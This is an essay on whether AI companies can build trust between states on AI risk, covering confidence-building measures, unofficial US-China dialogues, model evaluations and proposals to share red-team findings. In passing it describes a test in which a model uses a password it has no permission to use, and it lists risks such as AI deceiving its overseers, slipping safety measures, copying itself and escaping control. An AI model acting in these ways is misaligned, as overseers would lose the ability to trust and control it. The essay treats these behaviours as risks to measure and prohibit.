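# Can AI companies build trust between states on AI risk?

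## Confidence building, unofficial diplomacy and AI companies

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that states take so that they are less likely to misread or fear each other. Examples include a hotline between two capitals and a regular exchange of military data. Most of the familiar measures date from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each worried about starting a nuclear war by mistake. Diplomats and researchers now ask how similar steps could help with artificial intelligence (AI). The question is most pressing between the United States and China, where each government is uneasy about what the other's AI can do and how the other will use it.

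Private companies build the strongest AI models and hold most of the evidence about what those models can do, whereas governments owned the missiles of the Cold War and most of the data about them. Some people have therefore proposed that AI companies help build trust between states, chiefly by presenting test results at meetings on international security. Others would leave this to governments or to scientists with no commercial interest in AI.

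### Confidence-building measures

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas's study for the UN's disarmament research institute, starts from a standard definition of such measures: "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension" and to build mutual trust. The term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to tell each other about major military activities. The practice is older than the term, as Washington and Moscow had set up their hotline in 1963.

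Advance notice of missile launches shows how such a measure works. A country that detects a long-range missile in flight has only minutes to decide whether it is a test or an attack. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1988) requires the launching side to send the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down at least 24 hours beforehand, through permanent offices in the two capitals. For a launch from a submarine, the notice need only give the quarter of the ocean, or the sea or bay, where the launch will take place. This lets the other side recognise a test while learning very little about where the submarines are.

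*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) found no reported disruption to the launch notices since 1988, although most of the compliance record is confidential. The notices have outlived New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. A more ambitious plan from 2000, for Americans and Russians to work together in Moscow sharing early-warning data, was never carried out. The paper concludes that modest, clearly defined notice agreements have lasted where broad and intrusive systems often failed. It is harder to show that the notices have prevented a war than that they have lasted.

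Purpose distinguishes confidence-building measures from arms control treaties better than legal form does. An arms control treaty typically limits what states may own or do, whereas the 1988 agreement on launch notices leaves both sides free to build and test as many missiles as they like. Legal form is a poor guide because the agreement is, like a treaty, a signed text. It has unlimited duration, and either side may leave on a year's notice. Yet American officials proposed it as a confidence-building measure, and the two sides took it out of the draft of a larger arms reduction treaty to conclude it separately. The two categories sometimes overlap, since some confidence-building measures also limit what states may do by capping the number of large military exercises in a given period.

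Most such measures are also less formal than a treaty. Voluntary steps suit governments that do not want to stake their full credibility on a treaty, as Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. Such steps can start small, and private bodies can take them as well as states. They are also easy to abandon, which is convenient for a state that wants to withdraw but worrying for its neighbours. Puscas found that states in UN talks on autonomous weapons disagree about the role of confidence-building measures. Some insist that these measures must not replace binding rules, while others regard them as a worthwhile goal in themselves.

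Verification, unlike notification, means checking another party's statement without relying on that party's word. A launch notice is only a statement. The receiving side can compare it with its own radar and satellite data, but the 1988 agreement gives it no right to inspect anything. START I, the 1991 arms reduction treaty, went further by requiring each side to give the other access to the measurements that a missile broadcasts in flight, such as its speed and acceleration, and by restricting encryption of the signal. Those provisions lapsed in December 2009, while the launch notices continued.

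### Official and unofficial talks

States agree on such measures through talks, which diplomats classify by who takes part. Track I talks are between officials. Track 1.5 talks include both private individuals and officials acting in an unofficial capacity. Track II talks involve only private individuals. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) and NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, both use these definitions.

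The track labels describe who attends and do not guarantee that participants are independent of their governments. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, note that people in Track II talks may have close professional links to their governments so long as they speak for themselves. They also expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections, on average, than American ones. An employee of an AI company counts as a private person under these definitions and so belongs in Track 1.5 or Track II. People from industry already take part in such talks in related fields. In October 2025, some met former officials and academics in Beijing, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

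Unofficial talks are useful partly because nobody in them can bind a government. A participant can suggest an idea, see how the other side reacts, and then take home a better version or quietly drop it. USIP calls these ideas trial balloons. Some lead to official agreements, such as the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began in Track II talks.

Experts can also use the time to explain technical facts and terms, which matters because two delegations may use the same word for different things. The longest-running example in AI is a Track II dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that at a session in Munich in February 2025, the two sides put forward 20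 terms for AI risks and exchanged their definitions of nine. An American leader of the dialogue said in an interview in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that it was now looking for mechanisms that lower the risk of an unintended conflict.

The same dialogue shows how unofficial talks preserve contact when officials are not speaking. It met 14 times between October 2019 and June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). For part of that period, the two governments held no official dialogue on AI. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) dates their last one to May 2024 and the decision to start another to May 2026. The Munich session took place between those dates. Track 1.5 meetings also continue, and MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation*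 (2026) reports one in Beijing in August 2026 with AI on the agenda.

Such talks cannot make policy. USIP's specialists think they succeed most often when participants can pass what they learn to officials, for instance through confidential briefings. A channel, meaning a person or body that carries information or proposals from one state to another, needs someone in the receiving state who listens, but the link to officials is often weak. In the student prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li could find no mechanism that feeds the definitions in the Brookings and Tsinghua glossary into the work of the American standards agency.

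### Frontier AI companies, evaluations and security forums

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A single model of this kind can write software, analyse documents and answer scientific questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. It defines developers as the companies that train such models from scratch or significantly extend what they can do. These definitions apply regardless of nationality, so a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek qualifies whenever its models are within a year of the best. The Chinese government therefore also has domestic companies whose evidence other states might want.

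An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, and an evaluation finding is the result. In a capability test, the testers might give a model a practice computer network with hidden flaws and measure how far it gets in breaking in. The national-security concern behind such tests, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), is how much a model could help a malicious user carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In a behaviour test, the testers might give the model an ordinary office task, leave a password within its reach that it has no permission to use, and count how often it uses the password anyway. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

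Safeguards need to be tested separately from capabilities. In an example from Shoker and colleagues, a model's ability to produce information about nuclear physics is a capability, and its refusal to give specific details of bomb-building is a safeguard. They add that capabilities can improve with little change in safety. The distinction is useful for diplomacy because a company can often share its safety research without showing a competitor how to build a stronger model. Shoker and colleagues think this is why commercial laboratories are often willing to publish their evaluation methods.

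Government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested companies' models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes found problems that the developers then fixed. But outsiders need the company to give them access to anything beyond the public product.

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for any activity that confirms whether a specific claim is true, and they want independent auditors to do it. Verification between rival states has to meet a higher standard. Officials in Beijing may not trust an auditor who satisfies an insurer in London, and they would then be taking the auditor's word instead of the company's.

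A security forum, finally, is a meeting on international security that states attend or follow. The most formal is the UN Security Council, where the American and Chinese governments took opposing positions on AI governance in September 2025. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has considered confidence-building measures, though Puscas found that states had not yet discussed at length, in any multilateral body, what such measures for AI should contain. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 bring companies and governments together, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) treats them as the central venue for international work on AI. Closed Track II dialogues also count when their participants report back to officials. The setting affects how a company can use a finding. It can make a public statement before every major power in the Security Council,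 while a closed dialogue gives the other side's experts time to ask in detail how the company ran the test.

### What a state may want confidence about

Even if everyone believes an evaluation finding that a company presents at one of these meetings, a foreign government learns only about what the company tested. The government may be worried about something else.

A state may want to know about a model's properties, such as whether the model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs a power grid, or whether its safeguards fail under pressure. Evaluations address these questions directly.

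A government may also want to know about a company's conduct, such as whether it tests its models before using them, guards them against theft, and reports accidents. Brundage and colleagues argue that even rigorous tests of a model cannot answer these questions alone, because risk also arises from a company's hardware and decision-making, and because a company may run a model internally that it never releases. A government would also need evidence about the organisation, such as records, staff interviews and security reviews.

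A state may most want to know a rival government's intentions, which no test of a model measures. These include whether the rival will use the model in weapons or for coercion, and whether it will keep a promise not to.

Much of the dispute over whether AI companies can build trust between states is about whether a state can learn anything about another government's intentions from evidence about models and companies. There is good reason to doubt it. The same general-purpose model can help a hospital plan its staffing or an army plan its supplies, and its test scores don't show how a government will use it. A company's scrupulous conduct is also weak evidence of its government's plans. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the motives of private AI companies may diverge from those of the state that hosts them.

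Despite this doubt, information about a rival's AI capabilities can reassure a state, because a hostile government can act only with the means it has. If a state learns that its rival's best model cannot do a particular dangerous thing, it has one less reason for alarm, whatever the rival intends. This reassurance lasts only until the rival has a new model, and the state must believe that it has been told about the rival's best model, not just the best one on sale.

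Evidence might also help states judge intentions if providing it requires a sacrifice. A costly signal is an act that an insincere party would lose too much by imitating, so others can learn something from it. CSET's examples in AI include public commitments to test models, which damage the reputation of anyone who breaks them, and large investments in testing facilities, which require spending the money upfront. A company gives up little by publishing a flattering test result, so it is a weaker signal. If a government let foreign experts examine its leading companies closely, it would be accepting a real loss of secrecy, and its rivals could reasonably draw some conclusion from that.

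The missile notices mostly avoided this difficulty because each covered a single launch, and within the hour the other side could check by radar whether the missile had gone where announced. No comparable event shows what a government intends to do with an AI model.

### What a company might do

A company could enter this picture in three roles, and they demand different things of it.

An AI company could carry messages between states. Executives and researchers who meet officials in several countries can pass on a question, a warning or a trial proposal. This takes access and discretion, but the company need not disclose anything about its models. Guest and colleagues warn that officials may regard private participants in AI dialogues as making unauthorised efforts to influence foreign policy.

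An AI company could supply evidence by presenting evaluation findings, describing accidents or explaining how its safeguards work. In this role, access to ministers matters less than whether listeners have reason to believe the evidence. The company does not speak for its government, though foreign listeners may assume it does. CSET notes that compatible messages from companies and governments can make a commitment more credible, but that several signals sent at once can contradict one another.

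An AI company could also make commitments of its own. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to test their models for dangerous weaknesses, protect them against theft and publish plans for handling severe risks. ITU reports that, after the February 2025 deadline, a civil-society group counted six companies that had kept the commitments in full, four that had kept them in part and six that had fallen short. Individual companies also make commitments in their own safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed one policy in which the company promised to publish summaries of test results when it released a model, and to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections. Under those terms, a foreign government could read the summaries but would have no promise of a direct warning.

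## The case for using AI companies as a channel

People who want AI companies to help build trust between states argue that the companies know things about their models that governments do not. A government can count a rival's missile silos from a satellite, but it can learn little about an unreleased model without the help of the company that built it. In 2023, OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, held a workshop on how the companies' knowledge could help build confidence between states.

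Shoker and colleagues, who wrote up the proceedings, say the participants came from AI laboratories, government, academia and civil society. Some chose to remain anonymous. Ten of the 23 named authors worked at companies: five at OpenAI, two at Anthropic, two at the model-hosting firm Hugging Face and one at Microsoft. The rest came from Berkeley and from research centres in the United States and Britain. None of the 23 listed a Chinese institution or a government as an employer, so the proposals largely reflect Western guesses about what rival states would accept.

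### The six measures

The workshop produced six measures: documents about models, known as cards; marks that identify AI-made content; shared datasets and evaluations; shared incident reports; joint testing and crisis exercises; and hotlines between states. The proceedings describe these as measures that either AI laboratories or governments can carry out, without assigning particular ones to either. In practice, a company can do some of this work alone but needs a partner or a state for the rest.

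System cards are the easiest measure for a company to adopt. A system card is a document in which a developer sets out a model's intended uses, its known limitations and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Model cards and transparency reports serve much the same purpose. Readers learn what the model can do without getting access to it or learning enough to copy it, but they have trouble checking the claims. Shoker and colleagues point out that a card often describes the base model, before the developer has added safety training, whereas the public can use only the later version. A foreign laboratory that buys a subscription therefore cannot repeat the tests, and an adversary may have reasons to exaggerate or understate its own results. Workshop participants wanted joint testing to back up the cards.

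A company can also mark what its own models produce. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a text or image that software can later recognise, and a provenance record is an attached history of a file's origin and edits. In a crisis, these marks could help identify forgeries like the March 2022 video that falsely showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender. But rewording a text can remove its watermark, some kinds of image watermark don't survive compression, and a forger can add a watermark to genuine footage. One company's marks also don't cover models that other people run. Some governments may not want marks, since states sometimes choose a technology because nobody can trace its use to them.

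Under dataset and evaluation sharing, laboratories would pool examples of requests that a model should refuse, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon, and tests of whether it refuses them. Small developers that cannot afford a large group of outside experts would gain the most. A company can publish such a collection on its own if the contents are already public. American export rules restrict some technical information about weapons, so many laboratories test only with material the rules do not cover. Refusals work only against dangers that somebody has already thought of.

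Sharing incidents takes more cooperation, because although any company can describe its own accidents, a record that several states could use needs other contributors and a trusted body to keep it. The workshop suggested a database of international security incidents involving AI, perhaps with an emphasis on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Participants could not settle what would count as an incident. A dangerous new ability found in laboratory testing is very different from a disinformation campaign run with an old model. OpenAI was still working on this question three years later. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, reported that the company wanted shared global measures for classifying incidents in testing and in the real world.

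A company can supply a model and staff for joint exercises, but it has to find partners. A red team tries to make a model do harm to discover what it is capable of. In a collaborative version, people from several organisations or countries test the same model. In a table-top exercise, participants talk through an imagined crisis. The workshop's main precedent was Locked Shields, an annual cyber-defence exercise run by a NATO centre, which drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022 but was hardly an exercise between rivals. Even American competitors have found mutual testing difficult. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models. The two companies are still cooperating in other ways, and *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes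 their joint work with Google DeepMind on safety steps.

A company cannot set up a crisis hotline between states. After an incident, a hotline would let one government tell another whether a person or a machine had made the decision. But hotlines can fail. In February 2023, for example, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary. Workshop participants concluded that a hotline may work only if both sides agree that the danger is real and that talking reduces it.

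The US and China have since taken up a version of the idea. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. A company might well be the first to know of such an incident, and the speed of the official system would then depend on how quickly the company told its own government.

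The workshop left much of this practical detail open. In a summary published the month after the proceedings, Shoker and colleagues wrote that each measure still needed a timetable and a division of labour between public and private bodies.

### The 2024 proposal for a data exchange

In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) used the red teaming and evaluation measures to make a more pointed argument. They published it on the legal and security site Lawfare in March 2024, the day before the first meeting of states that had signed an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Two of the four authors, Andrew Reddie and Leah Walker, worked at the Berkeley lab. The other two, Sarah Shoker and Alan Hickey, worked on the Geopolitics Team at OpenAI, a company that would gain a diplomatic role under the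 proposal. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it does not make the argument wrong.

One proposal is a data exchange for military AI. The parties would share findings from red teams and evaluations so that each side understood the risks of the models in use. The proposal is based on missile launch notices, which Russia kept sending even after it invaded Ukraine.

The article argues that states are unlikely to accept a code of conduct for military AI without a scientific baseline, because each could otherwise bluff about its AI or play it down in negotiations. This is persuasive for detailed rules. Two governments could hardly agree to keep models above a certain level of hacking ability out of their armed forces if they had no common way to measure that ability. The argument is less persuasive for looser commitments. The article opens with several from 2023, including the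 American declaration and an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to start a dialogue on AI, which governments made without first agreeing on a set of test results.

The science is least ready for the detailed rules that most need a baseline. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, reviewed a later OpenAI blueprint for governing frontier AI and found that its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations, depend on methods that do not yet exist. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts AI with nuclear inspection. Inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, but AI has no equivalent measurement that all sides would accept.

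The argument for involving companies is that private laboratories hold most of the evidence, which was not the case in the Cold War. The 2023 proceedings add that diplomats cannot reassure foreign counterparts about domestic capabilities they do not know exist. Fujimoto and Benz also regard private development as a key difference between AI and nuclear weapons, but they conclude from this that companies competing to be first may undervalue national interests.

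However, companies do not have all the evidence, because the British and American AI safety institutes also test models. According to the 2024 article, Britain had given its institute £100 million, while $10 million had been proposed for the American one. These institutes could share evidence themselves, and *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International* (2025) recommends that they build confidence abroad by being open with their foreign counterparts. Companies are also less able to answer questions that bear closely on actual military use, because a defence ministry may adapt a general-purpose model, connect it to classified data and never tell the developer what it is for.

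The paper argues that a government might let a company share useful information because tests reveal what a model can do but much less about how the developer built it. It points to a public event at the 2023 DefCon hacker conference, where visitors probed several companies' models on a range of subjects, including cyber. Delegations from two states could do the same in private. Each could watch the model respond in a controlled setting without obtaining its training data or its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. If trust grew, they might later exchange the prompts that their red teams had used.

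This is probably the best part of the argument, because it removes the most obvious commercial reason for refusing. Armed forces still have a reason to refuse, because the capability itself is often the secret. A state whose model can break into a rival's command network loses that advantage once the rival finds out and repairs the flaw. Prompts are also awkward to share, because a prompt that reliably draws out a dangerous ability also shows people how to misuse the model.

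The authors' larger hope is that shared results would give states a common view of the risk. They accept that states will join a confidence-building regime only if those states already see the dangers the same way, and they don't take this agreement for granted. Test results could help produce it, either by confirming a danger or by showing that it has been exaggerated.

A government that sees no danger has little reason to join an exchange meant to persuade it that there is one. Starting small may partly solve this, because a sceptical ministry can read a published result and decide later whether to offer anything in return. Evidence will not help where the disagreement is about interests. After the balloon incident, for example, some researchers thought that the Chinese military saw confidence-building measures as a disadvantage to itself.

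American and Chinese views of AI risk seem to be converging. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that the Shanghai AI Lab, working with the safety organisation Concordia, requires tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release, and that Chinese standards point in the same direction. This makes a common view look attainable, though it is harder to say whether findings from Western companies contributed to the convergence.

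The article's most original argument is that if a developer or a state has already disclosed a flaw that later causes an incident, the other side has more reason to believe the incident was a malfunction. The 2023 proceedings include a relevant case. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its combat system had identified the plane as a military aircraft. If the United States had warned beforehand that the system could make this mistake, its account of an accident might have been easier to believe. A company's warning may be more credible than a defence ministry's if the company wrote it for ordinary customers long before any crisis, because it then looks less like an excuse prepared in advance.

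But a state that wanted to disguise an attack as an accident would have reason to announce a suitable flaw first. The other side could guard against this by asking for enough detail to reproduce the malfunction, but then it would also know how to trigger it in wartime. The article does not resolve this problem. Only flaws that the developer has since repaired may be safe to disclose in full.

The paper warns that red teaming and evaluations offer "only a partial view of a model's capabilities". Testers see only how a model responds to the prompts they try, and no team has time to try everything on a model with trillions of parameters. They can show that a dangerous ability exists by finding it, but if they find nothing, they may have missed it. A nervous rival mostly wants to know that an ability is absent, and the exchange would be weakest at showing that.

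The proposal also falls short of the argument for it. It is for signatories of the American-led declaration to exchange red-team insights and evaluation results, with help from the AI safety institutes. China responded to that declaration with its own initiative in October 2023. The exchange would therefore begin among states that had accepted an American text, and would still have to be extended to China, the rival whose fears matter most.

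### What the team's members have said since

It is unclear whether OpenAI still has a Geopolitics Team. Shoker writes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that she led it for about three years, then joined two other teams and left the company in June 2025. Miles Brundage, another of the workshop's authors from OpenAI, though not identified as a team member, left in October 2024, part of what Fortune (2024) called a string of high-profile resignations. He has since argued for independent auditing of frontier AI companies.

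Shoker's essay, from early 2026, criticizes how frontier AI companies talk about military use, though it does not revisit the data exchange. She writes that their policies are "vague by design" and change often, which keeps the leadership's options open. OpenAI banned all military use when she joined in 2021, but in 2024 it replaced that rule with language she found short on specifics. She wants companies to be much more forthright with the public and their own employees.

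A foreign government listening to an American AI company would want to know whether the American military uses the company's models, and for what. According to Shoker, who helped make the case for using AI companies as a channel, even the company's own staff may struggle to get a clear answer. The company could still be a good source on how a model behaves in tests, since a vague usage policy does not make test results less accurate. But the government would have reason to wonder what else the company was being vague about.

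### The argument in 2026

The strongest recent version of this case is also from OpenAI. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) argues that security policy will depend on better information from the AI laboratories, much as Cold War deterrence thinking depended on technical input from nuclear scientists. Pruet and colleagues consulted 18 experts, including former senior American officials and leaders of the national laboratories, and none felt confident predicting AI's effect on security.

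Their reasoning shows why a company's evidence could matter even if it revealed nothing about a government's intentions. When one country leads another in AI, the follower can wait, or it can attack the leader's AI programme before the lead grows. If AI improves gradually as developers add computing power, the follower would lose by attacking and could live with the results of waiting. If a small lead can suddenly turn into a decisive advantage, attacking starts to look better than accepting a worse defeat later. Nobody knows yet which of these is closer to the truth, but AI companies have some of the best data on how capability rises with computing power. If that data led a government to believe it had time to respond, it would be less likely to strike first.

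Pruet and colleagues also suggest figures that governments could track, such as the rate at which a country's computers can deliver AI output of a given quality, and the time its government would need to redirect that computing capacity to national purposes in an emergency. They do not propose that rivals exchange these figures, but the figures resemble Cold War missile data more than most test scores do, because they describe a country's total capacity.

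The same reasoning can also count against disclosure. If the laboratories' data showed that a sudden, decisive jump was near, an honest report would give the follower a reason to attack. Pruet and colleagues concede much of this. They call it a difficult question when releasing information about clandestine capabilities is stabilising, and they note that a clearer picture can encourage a state to start a war it expects to win. Everyone they consulted worked at an American institution, and their paper is mainly about helping leaders make policy. It gives governments a strong reason to obtain evidence from AI companies, but gives companies a much weaker reason to pass that evidence to a rival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, start from the same fear of preventive attack but look to the United States itself to provide reassurance.

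OpenAI's other proposals also leave the channel to governments. In May 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs backed an American-led international body that could include China, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. In July, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a body to govern the laboratories and guard against commercial pressure to race (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* asks nations to develop "trusted channels for sharing risk findings". In September, just before Altman addressed the UN Security Council, the company recommended that AI safety institutes around the world help set standards through the American government's AI centre.

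In all of these plans, states or public bodies would run the channel, and companies would supply evidence and submit to oversight. This role is smaller than the one the 2023 workshop envisioned, and easier to defend because a foreign government would not have to treat a company as a diplomat. Companies would still influence what information passes through the channel. Curi expected industry recommendations to strongly shape how the United States coordinates with China on AI risk, and a company that helps define an "incident" also helps decide which of its own failures a rival government will hear about.

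## The case for governments or neutral scientists instead

OpenAI's recent proposals would have public bodies run any channel. Other people would give companies an even smaller role. Some believe that only governments can reassure governments, while others want independent scientists to host the talks and call companies as witnesses when they need evidence.

### Leaving it to governments

A state that fears a rival's AI mostly fears what the rival's government will do with it, and a company cannot give assurances about that. Suppose an American AI executive told Chinese officials that the United States would never use his company's model against China's power grid. He would be guessing, because he does not see the military's plans and the president could decide otherwise the next day. An American official might also be mistaken or lying, but he would speak for the government that makes the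 decision, and China could hold that government to what he said.

Official contact may matter even more on the Chinese side. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes Brookings fellow Kyle Chan, who thinks even a limited official dialogue is valuable because it shows China's leaders want to engage. China Daily is a state newspaper, but Chan made the remark at a public event in Washington. Some Chinese experts agree. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January 2026 for official talks to resume, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

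The Brookings Institution has published a fairly detailed plan for such contact. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that technical experts from the two countries' government agencies meet regularly, and perhaps promise to talk sooner if something urgent happens. The experts would compare how they test models before release and how they contain them. They might start with cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could wreck critical infrastructure.

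Under this plan, each side would adopt only the practices it found useful for its own reasons, and neither would trade anything. The precedent is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander think both governments already wanted that restraint and negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Such an arrangement needs little verification, because a government that adopts a safety test for its own benefit gains nothing by cheating.

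Others want more from official talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would like them to set some limits on both countries' AI, and the analyst Paul Triolo would like them to define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas are too ambitious for governments that trust each other so little.

The main reason for preferring officials is that they can bind a state and know its plans. This reason is weaker when officials only exchange best practices. Such exchanges bind nobody, and a testing specialist in a civilian agency may know no more about war plans than a company engineer does. The specialist's remaining advantage is that she reports to a government, so what she learns reaches people who can act on it.

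Officials can also waste the opportunity. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). MacCarthy and Schonander blame the choice of delegates, since Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, calls the meeting "shambolic" in *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) and attributes its failure to poor diplomatic preparation.

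In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. They wrote just after a summit that produced no formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line. A line alone may achieve little, because either side can refuse a call, as happened during the balloon incident. Officials who already know each other are probably more likely to answer.

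Even advocates of official contact rely on unofficial visitors to prepare for it. In April 2026 Steven Kelly of the same institute went to Shanghai and Beijing with two colleagues from other organisations to discuss loss of control, the danger that AI systems become too capable and independent for people to oversee. They spoke with Chinese researchers, officials and people from industry. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) stress in *Ahead of Beijing* that they travelled as researchers, not government representatives. Kelly and Beall had both held US government posts, and Elmgren had worked at OpenAI.

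Officials would also have to agree on what to tell each other. An article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy suggests a standard definition of a critical AI incident. It could include theft of a model's weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and significant loss of control. Companies would report such incidents within about 72 hours, the window that New York's RAISE Act already sets.

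Most of that list is usable, though "behaviors outside intended limits" could cover almost any bug. The duty to report falls on companies, and the article sets no deadline for a government to pass a report on to a rival. A delay of 72 hours is reasonable for learning from an accident but far too long if a country's networks are failing and its generals are deciding whether they are under attack. Chan would avoid some of these difficulties by starting with "selective sharing", in which the two governments would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, before trying to negotiate what each must disclose.

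Officials can promise more than a company can, but rival states must still decide whether to believe them. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and incident channel the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 have no verification or enforcement mechanisms.

### Scientists as hosts, companies as witnesses

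Governments are parties to the rivalry, and companies have products to sell. Scientists with neither role could question both and might more easily win their trust. Companies struggle to look neutral. In a 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry responded with a sharp rebuke in September. After that, Beijing would be unlikely to accept Anthropic as the host of a neutral meeting.

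Guest and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describe how to run a better dialogue. They say the money should come from foundations with no strong party ties and no reputation for being hawkish or dovish towards the countries involved. Most participants should be technical people, and none should officially represent a government. Singapore or Switzerland would make a good venue because both get on fairly well with Washington and Beijing. Nobody should reveal who said what. The hosts should steer people away from bargaining and towards working out answers together, which is easier with technical questions because they more often have a right answer.

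The guidance does not exclude company staff, but it gives reasons for caution. People who build AI may focus more on its promise than its dangers. Their employers may not let them attend for fear that they will reveal technical insights to rivals, a risk that IAPS's *Topics for track IIs* tries to reduce by choosing safer subjects. Guest and colleagues also want participants to understand how little influence some of them have over their own organisations. A company's safety researcher may sincerely support a limit that the company later ignores, and her foreign counterparts will feel less betrayed if they already knew she could not promise anything.

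Guest and colleagues suggest spending little time in such meetings on military uses of AI, because talk of national security encourages people to think about winning. That is sensible for a meeting about accidents, but it limits what the meeting can do for trust between states. Military uses are a large part of what rival governments fear, and a dialogue that avoids them can't offer much reassurance about them. The evidence behind the advice is also fairly thin. It comes from three earlier cases, handbooks mostly about violent conflicts, and the researchers' own work in AI governance, which had given them limited experience of such dialogues.

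### What the scientists' dialogues have produced

One of those authors, Fynn Heide, went on to help run dialogues of this kind as a co-founder of the Safe AI Forum. The forum supports a series of meetings that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang began in October 2023. According to the series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

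The meetings have produced a series of joint statements. At the first, near Oxford, the scientists called for governments to require independent audits of frontier developers and for developers to share risk assessments with the authorities, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines against AI systems that copy themselves autonomously, deceive their creators or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September they called for research into ways to verify the safety claims that developers and states make. In Shanghai in July 2025 they asked for an international body to support red lines that outsiders could verify. The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, led to a declaration on loss of control, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign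 the IDAIS London Declaration*.

The scientists also took their proposals to senior Chinese officials and company executives in Beijing and Shanghai, and the organisers report that officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines. None of the statements committed a government or company to anything.

Company staff did take part, and most of them were Chinese. The signatories in Beijing included the chief executives of the AI developers Zhipu AI and RealAI and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Zhipu's chief scientist and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice. Bowman was the only listed signatory from an American frontier AI company at the first three meetings.

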